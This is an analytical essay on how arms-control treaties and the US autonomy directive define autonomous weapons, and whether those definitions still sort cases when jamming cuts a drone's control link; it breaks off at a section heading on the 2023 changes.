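# How arms-control texts define autonomous weapons, and whether the definitions survive jamming

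## What the definitions must sort, and what jamming changes

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most governments, lawyers and campaigners accept something close to this definition, but they disagree about details that determine which weapons a treaty or military directive would cover. Some texts classify a weapon by whether an operator controls it, some by whether it has a communications link to an operator, and others by whether a person approved the target.

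Jamming is a hard test for all of these definitions. An enemy who jams the radio link to a weapon in flight stops the operator from controlling it or approving any target not already approved. A drone that someone was steering may then crash, turn for home, or go on to attack. If it attacks, whether it was an autonomous weapon all along or became one when the link failed depends on the wording of the definition.

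Much of the international drafting takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The Group works by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. Reuters counted 128 states in the talks (Le Poidevin, 2026). In September 2026 they adopted the Group's final report by consensus (United Nations, 2026). Most states arrived at the treaty's Review Conference in November wanting a binding agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). But Russia blocked formal negotiations, Stanciuc reported in *You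 cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

### Identify, select, engage

The verbs "identify", "select" and "engage" recur in the definitions. Suppose a soldier watching a road through a drone's camera sees a tractor, a lorry and a tank. The soldier identifies the tank by recognising it as a tank, selects it by choosing it as the target, and engages it by flying the drone into it. Software can do any of these jobs, and a machine that did all three without the soldier would meet almost any definition of an autonomous weapon.

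In real weapons, the division of work between people and machine is less clean. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, uses the Israeli Harpy as an example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Before launch, people decide that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. After launch, the Harpy picks up an emission, compares it with the library and dives on a confirmed match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. So people do much of the identifying in advance and leave the weapon to pick out the particular radar.

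Sari calls that last step individuation and argues that the boundary of the definition belongs there because of a duty in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify what they are about to attack, and Sari reads this duty as applying to the specific object. Mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a class, but that does not establish that the object a sensor has just found is a launcher rather than a civilian van.

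### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in terms of a "loop". *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) ties the term to one task, choosing specific targets. With a human in the loop, a person chooses an individual target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon uses its autonomy only to hit them. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses the targets while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon chooses the targets and nobody can monitor or stop it.

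The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, can move between these positions. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could track (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The sailor is then on the loop. The Harpy has nobody in or on the loop from the start.

A person who supervises from a distance is on the loop only while the link works. If jamming cuts the link, a supervised weapon becomes an unsupervised one with no change to its software, and the operator of a drone ten kilometres away cannot disable it by hand. The older defensive systems largely escape this problem because, as Scharre and Horowitz point out, the crew is on the same ship or base and can disable the weapon by hand after a communications failure.

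Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, would drop the "loop" vocabulary because it suggests continuous oversight that even ordinary missiles lack. *Principles into Practice* illustrates the confusion with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a hostile aircraft on radar and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and homes in. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the decision to launch or only the guidance.

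Sources also differ on whether the labels describe a weapon's current situation or its abilities. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction". A drone with that ability would fit the definition even while an operator was watching it over a working link. In Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, the same drone has a human on the loop until the link fails.

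### Choosing a target and choosing a type of target

The AMRAAM is close to a fire-and-forget weapon, which needs no guidance from a person after launch and often can't be recalled. Scharre and Horowitz note that this has been the norm for projectiles since the sling and stone. Their first homing example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It had no link and no supervisor after launch, but they still class it as a weapon with a human in the loop because the submarine's crew had found a ship and fired at it. A definition based only on the absence of a link would include some eighty years of torpedoes and missiles.

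The Wren's seeker, though, could not tell which ship the crew meant. The crew's choice held because the torpedo had little time and little sea in which to find anything else. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, and firing it without a known radar ahead would waste it. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air. Its users can send it out with no particular radar in mind, even if its sensor is no more sophisticated than the HARM's.

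A crew that fires a HARM has chosen a particular target, while a crew that launches a Harpy has chosen only a type of target and an area. Under most modern definitions, that difference matters more than whether the weapon has a radio. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but not a particular model of tank. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) takes much the same approach, since a weapon can still meet its definition even if an operator set the parameters of its targets.

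### What the link carries, and what jamming removes

A remotely piloted drone sends video down to its operator, who sends commands up to steer it, approve a strike or call one off. In *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links*, Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner define jamming as intentional interference by radio signals powerful enough to disrupt the receiver. The wanted signal still arrives, but the receiver often can no longer extract anything meaningful from it.

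Because video and commands travel as separate signals, a drone can lose one and keep the other. If it loses only the command signal, the operator can watch a strike but cannot stop it. If it loses only video, the operator can still call off the strike but has little information for deciding whether to. A definition based only on whether "the link" exists does not clearly classify the drone in either situation.

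A drone can also work out where it is using signals from satellites such as those of GPS. These signals are very weak when they reach the receiver, which makes them easy to disturb, as Dułowicz and colleagues explain. Jamming them does not in itself affect the operator's link, so the operator may still be able to see through the camera and abort the attack. Losing satellite navigation affects whether a weapon stays inside its assigned area, which matters a good deal for a munition that searches an area for targets, but it does not determine whether a person can intervene. In practice, drones often lose satellite navigation and the operator's link together, since many jammers attack both. *Counter-Drone Systems* (Holland Michel, 2019) listed 362 products that could stop a drone, 259 of which used some form of jamming.

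A jammed drone's response depends on its lost-link behaviour, which its makers or users program in advance. Holland Michel found that a drone whose control link fails will usually land or fly back to its starting point. Some crash, and some hover until the battery runs out, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *What is Drone Jamming and How Can it Be Countered?*. A drone may also continue its mission without the link. Scharre and Horowitz listed the ability to operate without communications among the general advantages of autonomy, and the war in Ukraine has since given armies a strong reason to want it.

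"Carry on" can mean very different things, however. A drone may carry on along a route, towards one vehicle that a person marked, or into a search for vehicles that no person has seen. Somebody chose each of these behaviours beforehand, but whoever chose the search was deciding about a kind of situation, before anyone knew what would be in front of the camera.

### Five cases

Five cases, lettered A to E, span the range of weapons at issue. Anyone who drafts a definition has to decide whether each one counts as an autonomous weapon.

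Case A is remote piloting. An operator chooses the target on a video feed and steers the drone until impact. If the link fails, the drone lands, returns or crashes, and the attack ends.

In Case B, the locked target, the operator marks one vehicle on the screen. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone keeps tracking that vehicle with its camera and strikes it. Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres per second and loses its link 750 metres from the vehicle. If the vehicle is stationary, the drone flies unsupervised for 30 seconds before it strikes. If the vehicle is driving directly away at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), the gap closes at only 15 metres per second, so the drone is unsupervised for 50 seconds, and the vehicle travels 500 metres in that time.

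That is far enough to enter a village or pull up beside a bus. The operator chose the vehicle but could not know where it would be when the drone hit it. IHL also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and Sari notes that nobody can judge this without knowing the target's surroundings. Cruise missiles have long had the same gap in supervision. They can fly for several hours with nobody watching the target just before impact, but they mostly go to fixed places, and a moving vehicle's surroundings are harder to predict.

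Case C, the lost and regained target, begins in the same way, but the vehicle passes out of view, behind a barn or under trees, and the software strikes whatever then matches best. That may be the vehicle the operator marked or another of similar shape. The operator selected a particular vehicle, but the software had to find it again. B and C could involve the same model of drone running the same program, and differ only in whether the vehicle passes out of view.

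In case D, search after jamming, a human approves each strike while the link works. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone searches an area and attacks any vehicle of a type that a human chose earlier, so no human chooses the individual targets. The enemy determines when this change happens during the flight.

Case E has no control link from launch onward. Its users send a munition to an area to find and attack any emitter in its stored library, as the Harpy does. C-UAS Hub's *RF Jamming* notes that jamming the control link has no effect on drones that fly without an active radio link. The weapon in E therefore picks the individual target from the start, as the weapon in D does after jamming.

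### What it can do, what it was designed to do, what it did

A definition can sort these cases by the weapon's capability, its design, or its use on a given mission, and texts often mix these criteria. The US directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, a semi-autonomous system as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected, and an operator-supervised system as one "designed to" let operators step in. A drone that can select and engage targets on its own, but whose owners intend it to engage only those an operator has selected, seems to fit the first two definitions.

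Scharre and Horowitz preferred intention throughout, and wrote "is intended to" into their own definition of an autonomous weapon. They had good reason to, because a homing missile that locks on after launch may, like a loitering munition, be able to recognise only a class of targets, so a test of the seeker alone would not distinguish them. But outsiders cannot inspect intention, and a commander can change it with an order. The GGE's working definition instead depends on what a system can do, whatever its design purpose or primary function, as the Group's Chair stated in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

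Put to the five cases, the questions give different answers.

| Case | Can the software pick a new target? | Did its makers mean it to? | Who picks with the link working? | Who picks under jamming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, remote piloting | No | No | Operator | Nobody; the attack ends |
| B, locked target | Depends on the tracker | No | Operator | Operator, before the link failed |
| C, lost and regained target | Yes | Unclear | Operator | Software |
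| D, search after jamming | Yes | Yes, as a fallback | Operator | Software |
| E, no link from launch | Yes | Yes | No link; software picks | Software |

Case D shows most plainly how judging by use differs from judging by capability. Suppose two identical drones of this kind leave the same truck and one is jammed. Judged by use, only the jammed drone was an autonomous weapon that day, and nobody could have known before launch which one it would be. Use is therefore a poor basis for a rule about what an army may build or buy, though investigators would still want to know after a strike how the drone had operated. Judged by capability, the two drones are alike both before launch and in flight, because jamming the link removes the operator's approval without changing what the drone can do. A software update between flights could change its capability.

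Case B is harder for a capability test to sort. If the tracker stops when it loses the vehicle, the drone cannot select a target, and even when jammed it remains a weapon that a human aimed. If the tracker can switch to the next best match, it has that ability on every flight, even when the vehicle stays in view. A capability test strict enough to cover case C would then cover case B too.

Treating whatever happens under jamming as a malfunction resolves only some of the cases. The US directive's glossary lists jamming among the causes of "failure", meaning a loss of intended functionality. That describes case A well enough, but not case D, where the drone does exactly what its programmers prepared it to do once the link is lost. In case C, whether the strike on the wrong vehicle was a fault or a selection depends on what the makers meant the software to do when it lost sight of the right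 one. A drafter who hoped to rely on capability alone would therefore still have to consider design.

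## Tests written into earlier arms treaties, 1907 to 2008

Drafters of earlier arms treaties also had to distinguish between weapons that looked alike or had more than one use. They usually chose a stand-in for the danger that worried them, something an officer or inspector could measure or observe, such as the weight of a bomblet or the distance a missile flew in a test. They seldom tried to define human control or intention in full. A few of their rules deal directly with weapons that their users can no longer control.

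### When control ends: the Hague rules of 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. Its drafters stated in the preamble that they could not yet forbid such mines, so they set rules for mines that are no longer under anyone's control. Article I, in the text published by the US State Department, requires free-floating mines to become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they have missed their mark.

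In each case an event triggers the duty, and the makers have to build in the response beforehand because nobody can send a command to a drifting mine. A clockwork timer or a plug that dissolves in seawater would work. The convention does not define "control", but this mattered little for mines, since a crew that has sailed away has plainly lost control of the mines it laid.

For a drone, the time limit would have an even clearer starting point, because the link fails at a definite moment. But an hour is far too long. In case B the drone strikes within a minute of being jammed, and in case D it could search for the whole hour. A mine in a current of 4 kilometres an hour drifts 4 kilometres before it must be harmless, while a Harpy covers 185 kilometres in the same time. A drafter who borrowed the Hague rule would have to set the limit in seconds or minutes, or limit distance instead.

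The torpedo rule comes closer to case C, because a weapon can miss only a mark that somebody chose. Torpedoes of 1907 ran on a preset course, so a device that sank the torpedo at the end of its run would satisfy the rule without detecting the miss. A homing torpedo that can turn and search again has no such clear end to its attack, and neither does the drone in case C. The drone might be said to have missed when the vehicle goes behind the barn, or only when the software stops its search. If drafters chose the moment the vehicle leaves view, the rule would permit the strike in case B and forbid the one in case C.

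Article III also requires the owners of anchored mines that "cease to be under surveillance" to notify shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. Such a warning helps with a minefield, which stays in place, but not with a drone that will attack within minutes.

Under Article VII, the convention applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the text, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. Its wording also covers only contact mines, not influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. The same history nonetheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines.

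### Who or what sets off the explosion

Land mine rules had to distinguish bombs that soldiers detonate from bombs that their victims set off. The CCW's Amended Protocol II, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), defines a mine as a munition designed to explode when a person or vehicle is present, comes near or touches it. It classes bombs that people place by hand and set off manually, by remote control or with a timer separately, as "other devices". It defines remote control as "control by commands from a distance".

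A roadside bomb with a radio trigger is therefore an "other device", while one with a pressure plate is a mine. Jamming stops the radio-triggered bomb from exploding, much as it ends the attack in case A, but does not affect the pressure plate or the munition in case E.

A bomb could have both triggers, with a radio command setting it off while the signal arrives and a pressure plate that arms when the signal stops. This is the ground equivalent of case D. The Protocol's general definition of a mine seems to cover such a bomb, since its makers designed it to explode under a victim in at least one mode. But the narrower definition of an anti-personnel mine applies only to a mine "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the makers could argue that the radio was the primary trigger and the plate a fallback.

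The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, leaves "primarily" out of its definition. It covers any mine "designed to be exploded by" the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so the bomb with two triggers is banned whichever mode its makers considered the main one. Germany and several other states had declared that "primarily" was in the Protocol only to keep anti-vehicle mines out of the anti-personnel category when they carried anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tampers with the mine. The Ottawa Convention expressly exempts those mines, which makes the word unnecessary.

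The same choice of words would decide case D, a drone that selects its own targets only when jammed. A rule on weapons "primarily designed" to select their own targets would probably not cover it, but a rule on weapons "designed to" do so would. The CCW's Protocol IV of 1995, on blinding lasers, is more explicit. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", and a rule with similar wording would cover a drone that selects targets only as a fallback.

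The laser protocol's ban still depends on what a weapon was designed to do, and it exempts blinding that is incidental to the legitimate use of other lasers. A military laser made for another purpose may therefore be able to blind someone without being a prohibited weapon. The same distinction could exempt the tracker in case C if its makers never meant it to switch vehicles.

The mine definitions were practical because the trigger is a physical part. The Ottawa Convention allows the Claymore, a charge that throws steel balls in one direction, when a soldier fires it by command, and prohibits it when a tripwire does. The steel and explosive are identical, but anyone who finds the weapon can see which trigger it has. A drone's fallback mode can't be identified this way because it has no visible physical part.

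### Time limits, failure rates and enemy action

Amended Protocol II has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Its strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance, because they are hard to fence or mark. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

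Of 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 may fail to self-destruct by day 30, and at most ten may still work on day 120. If the full 10% fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable 99 of every 100 that remain (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). The Protocol describes self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. This makes a good back-up because a battery runs down without needing a signal to arrive or a mechanism to fire.

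An army can test these figures by laying a batch of mines with inert charges and counting how many remain active. Other governments have to rely on its account of the result, because the Protocol provides for annual reports and consultations but not inspections. States could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

Anti-personnel mines laid in other ways may lack these features if soldiers monitor the area, mark its perimeter and keep civilians out. If an army loses control of the area through enemy military action, Article 5(3) suspends its duties to guard and clear the mines until it regains control. The mines stay live in the meantime, but enemy forces who take the area must, as far as feasible, protect civilians from them.

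Article 5(3) is nearly the reverse of the Hague rule, which requires a floating mine to become harmless once the side that laid it loses control of it. Jamming is also enemy action, so a drafter writing rules for drones could follow either model. Under the Hague model, the army must prepare for jamming by building a drone that disarms itself, whereas under Article 5(3) it would be excused because the enemy cut the link. That excuse makes some sense for a minefield, because soldiers cannot guard ground they no longer hold. It is harder to defend for a drone, whose makers expect jamming and choose in advance what the drone does when it loses its link.

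### The five conditions for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. The United Nations text of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans those whose explosive submunitions each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Negotiators had to decide whether any weapon of this general design was acceptable. The United Kingdom called the clause on this question one of the most important in the convention, and Spain said that exceptions should identify weapons that would not cause unacceptable harm to civilians, according to the negotiating record published by the convention.

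The resulting Article 2(2)(c), quoted by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, excludes a munition that meets five conditions meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

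The limit of fewer than ten submunitions is a proxy for how widely an attack spreads. According to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, one attack with cluster munitions can deliver hundreds or many thousands of submunitions. The French Ogre artillery shell held 63, and Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) gives its footprint as 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. That is one bomblet for every 160 to 290 square metres. Limiting the number of submunitions also limits how many can lie unexploded afterwards.

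The minimum weight reinforces the limit on the number of submunitions. An Ogre bomblet weighed 244 grams, and a full load weighed about 15.4 kilograms, enough for only three submunitions of more than four kilograms each. A heavy submunition also has room for the sensor and electronics that the other conditions require. Norway proposed combining the criteria, including weight, and a delegation that supported the idea said it would keep the exemptions limited and define them more accurately.

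The single-target condition is a proxy for accuracy, since a submunition that looks for a vehicle should do less damage to whatever lies between vehicles. The two electronic features address submunitions that land without finding a target. Self-destruction alone would not have been enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that experts think such features reduce the problem of unexploded submunitions but do not eliminate it. The Ogre also had a self-destruct feature, and France withdrew it from service in connection with signing the convention.

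A munition must pass all five tests to avoid counting as a cluster munition. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* points out that one with fewer than ten submunitions still counts if they are not designed to engage single targets. The American CBU-97 has warheads that use sensors to look for vehicles, but it fails because it releases ten submunitions, one too many. Combining the tests made up for the weakness of each. A maker can design around a weight limit fairly easily, but not when the munition also needs a sensor, two safety mechanisms and fewer than ten submunitions.

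Because of the single-target condition, a broad ban on weapons that select targets would cover some munitions that the cluster convention deliberately left lawful. A permitted submunition falls over an area, searches with its own sensor and attacks what it finds. Nobody has picked out the vehicle it hits, and there is no link to jam. It works much like the munition in case E but searches a far smaller area for far less time. In 2008 negotiators treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a protection for civilians, because they were comparing it with weapons that hit everything in the area.

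### Differences a satellite can see

Cold War nuclear treaties needed tests that each side could check on the other's territory. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, limited long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Neither country ratified it, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They relied on "national technical means" such as satellites to check compliance.

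Bombers posed a problem because one airframe could have several uses. The SALT II text of 1979, available from the Federation of American Scientists, names existing types such as the B-52 and the Tupolev-95. It counts every aircraft of those types unless the aircraft has "functionally related observable differences" showing that it cannot do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

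A difference must satisfy both halves of the phrase. A painted stripe fails because it has no bearing on whether an aircraft can drop bombs, and a changed navigation program fails because no satellite can detect it, though it may well affect that ability. Removing the bomb bay would satisfy both halves. The treaty set a weaker standard for distinguishing existing heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not, accepting any externally observable difference.

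The method did not work for some aircraft, so the two governments settled their status by agreement. They declared the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, to be a different type from the heavy bombers "in their current configuration". The United States also conceded that the Soviet Backfire bomber would not count as a heavy bomber, as Croker (2012) recounts in a study of weapons with several missions, which he calls "gray area" weapons.

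Some missiles could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, known as MIRVs. Nobody could count the warheads inside a closed nose cone from orbit, so the treaty classified missiles by their recorded flight tests. After a single test with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with only one warhead.

During those tests, missiles radioed back measurements of their performance, called telemetry. SALT II also barred the United States and the Soviet Union from encrypting this data if doing so impeded verification. Each side thus gave the other some access to the inner workings of its weapons, though only during tests.

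The treaty excluded unarmed drones from its definition of a cruise missile if they had externally observable differences from cruise missiles, and it barred either side from converting them into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. If anyone flight-tested or deployed one of these drones to deliver weapons, every drone of that type counted as a weapon carrier.

### Range, armed drones and a launcher's software

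The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the range of a new ballistic missile is the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it. The range of a new cruise missile is the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. As with MIRVs, one missile with a prohibited range puts its whole type under the ban. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

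The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre threshold did not prevent disputes about facts. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, in violation of the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) found little sign that Russia had acknowledged the missile's ability to reach the banned ranges. Russia maintained that it had never developed or tested the missile for those ranges. Both governments still accepted the threshold and knew what evidence would settle the dispute.

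Armed drones led to a dispute over the INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The treaty defines one as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies by aerodynamic lift for most of its path, and covers those launched from the ground to deliver weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) argued that heavy American combat drones fully met this definition, a complaint Russia had made since 2001. The wording gave this argument some support, because a Reaper has no pilot on board, flies on wings and carries weapons much further than the treaty's minimum range of 500 kilometres.

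The United States replied that "missile" means a one-way system, so the treaty did not restrict its drones, including the Predator and Reaper, which return and fly again. DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reported this argument from a State Department fact sheet. That is a natural reading of "missile", and the treaty's definition of a launcher, which describes fixed and mobile launching equipment, does not fit a runway well. But the definition of a cruise missile does not require the vehicle to be expendable, and the negotiators of 1987 had no pressing reason to add that requirement.

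One-way attack drones fit the definition on either government's reading. The Iranian Shahed-136 does not return, and its commonly cited range is 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres (Reed 2026, *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*). Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones?* argues that such weapons are missiles. The United States now fields its own drone of this class, LUCAS, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. If the treaty had survived, the American argument about reusable aircraft would not have exempted any one-way attack drone that could fly more than 500 kilometres.

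None of these arguments depended on whether a drone had an operator or a working link. Jamming cannot change how far a weapon can travel on its fuel, so the weapon's classification under the INF definition stays the same after the link fails. This is because the definition leaves out whether an operator controls the weapon, which a rule on autonomy has to address.

Another INF dispute involved software. The American Aegis Ashore missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland use a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia said the sites violated the treaty. The State Department answered that they lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk, and that the launchers had never fired a prohibited missile. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists judged that Russia's complaint failed under the treaty's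 wording, because no prohibited ground launch had taken place while the treaty was in force.

A critic in Peace Magazine countered that the components ashore were the same as those on warships. If so, an outside observer could not have seen the difference that mattered. Janes reported that on 18 August 2019, just over two weeks after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk variant from a Mk-41 on land. The test showed that the launcher's appearance revealed little about what it could fire, though it did not prove that the European sites could have done the same.

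### Which of these tests would work on software

The table below applies some of the older rules to the five cases by analogy. In the Ottawa row, a weapon designed to pick its own target takes the place of a mine that its victim sets off.

| Borrowed rule | A, remote piloting | B, locked target | C, lost and regained target | D, search after jamming | E, no link from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
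| Hague: harmless an hour after control ends | Complies if the warhead disarms | Strike allowed | Strike allowed within the hour | Search allowed for an hour | Must disarm an hour after launch |
| Hague: harmless after missing its mark | Complies if the warhead disarms | Strike allowed | Strike on another vehicle forbidden | Unclear; nobody chose a mark | Unclear; nobody chose a mark |
| Ottawa: "designed to" | Not covered | Not covered if the tracker stops when it loses the vehicle | Depends on the design | Covered | Covered |
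| INF: range of 500 to 5,500 km | Depends on range | Depends on range | Depends on range | Depends on range | Depends on range |

The rows that separate the cases best depend on what the software does, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to check. Software has no weight or range to limit, and limiting computing power would not help much, since a Harpy only needs to match radar signals against a library. Flight time, search area and warhead size can be measured, and limiting them would reduce the harm that cases D and E could cause, but the same limits would apply to a long-range drone with a pilot in control throughout. Later drafters looked for a number that measured autonomy itself but never agreed on one.

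Visible features are even less help in telling the cases apart. The drones in cases A to D can have the same airframe, antenna and camera, because software can find a vehicle using the same picture that a pilot uses to steer. A drone with no camera or other seeker could not search for vehicles, so the missing seeker would be a functionally related observable difference of the kind SALT II required. But it would also make the drone useless for remote piloting.

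The flight-test rule is the most promising of the three. Inspectors could put several vehicles in a field, have an operator mark one, jam the link and then hide the marked vehicle behind a screen. A case A drone would land, return or crash. A drone with a strict tracker would break off, a case C drone would turn towards another vehicle, and a case D drone would begin to search. A treaty could then count every drone of a type after one of them searched, as SALT II counted every missile of a type after one MIRV test.

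But long-range missile tests are hard to hide, whereas an army can test a drone's search program in a field or a computer simulation. Classifying weapons by type also works less well for software. SALT II counted a converted bomber once it left the workshop, and a satellite might see it leave. A software update can convert a thousand drones without moving any of them, so a drone that breaks off its attack in front of inspectors may search for targets the following week.

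Counting every drone with suitable hardware as autonomous would remove the need to inspect the software. SALT II similarly counted all the launchers in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRV launchers. But such a rule would cover cases A and B along with C and D, and so would abandon the distinction that a definition of autonomous weapons is supposed to draw.

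## The United States directive and its lost-communications rule, 2012 to 2026

The US military's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version (Department of Defense, 2012) on 21 November 2012. According to Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), it made the United States the first country with an official policy on such weapons. One of its sentences dealt with a weapon that loses its communications link. The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023 with a new version of the same title (Department of Defense, 2023), which omits that sentence.

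The directive tells the department's staff how to develop and use weapons. It is neither a treaty nor a statute, so the department can change it without asking Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA.

### How the directive defines selection

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive both classify weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous system can select targets by itself once activated, while a semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that does not wait for approval but lets an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2023 version drops "human" from the 2012 term "human operator" but defines an operator as a person.

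Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. The operator has to keep control only over which targets to attack. Neither version of the directive sets a time limit on that choice or requires the operator to be watching at the moment of impact, so a selection made before jamming still counts afterwards.

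In 2012 the directive's glossary defined "target selection" as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 version changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement. "Determination" describes a decision, but "identification" could also describe recognising an object, and the directive allows semi-autonomous software to identify "potential targets". When software strikes whatever it recognises, identifying a potential target is hard to distinguish from selecting one.

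The phrase "specific target group" lets an operator select several objects at once. An operator who selects a column of six tanks can leave the weapon to choose which one to hit. The 2012 version used the phrase without defining it, so a manufacturer could have argued that all the tanks of one model in a valley were a specific group. The 2023 glossary prevents that reading by excluding types of target. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the new text for the Center for a New American Security in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He calls this the most significant clarification in the directive, because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon, and notes that the undefined phrase had caused considerable confusion.

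### Missiles that find their target after launch

Both versions of the directive class homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, even though the seeker has to pick out the target by itself. This classification applies only if users follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets an operator has selected. The directive calls the space in which the seeker can find targets its "acquisition basket".

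A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 400 seconds to reach a ship 100 kilometres away. In that time, a ship moving at 36 kilometres an hour can travel 4 kilometres in any direction, so the missile may have to search a circle of about 50 square kilometres. The crew should fire only if they have good reason to think no other ship will be inside that circle. At twice the distance, the circle is four times as large, and the crew should be correspondingly less confident.

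The seeker may be unable to tell a warship from a ferry. The missile is semi-autonomous because of the crew's knowledge of the area and their timing, so the same missile fired into a busy strait in the hope of finding something would not meet the condition.

### The sentence on lost communications

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 directive applied to semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" other than those "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

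The rule only prohibited a jammed drone from choosing a new target itself. The drone could still land, fly home, crash or continue towards a vehicle that the operator had already selected. The word "degraded" extended the rule to partial failures, such as when a drone can still receive commands but cannot send video.

The lost-communications rule's position in the directive limited its force. Paragraph 4.c listed the weapons that could skip a special review by senior officials, and the rule was part of the entry for semi-autonomous weapons. Paragraph 4.d required senior approval for any weapon whose intended use fell outside that list. So although the rule used the word "must", a military service that wanted a drone to search for targets after jamming could still ask for permission to build one.

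### What changed in 2023

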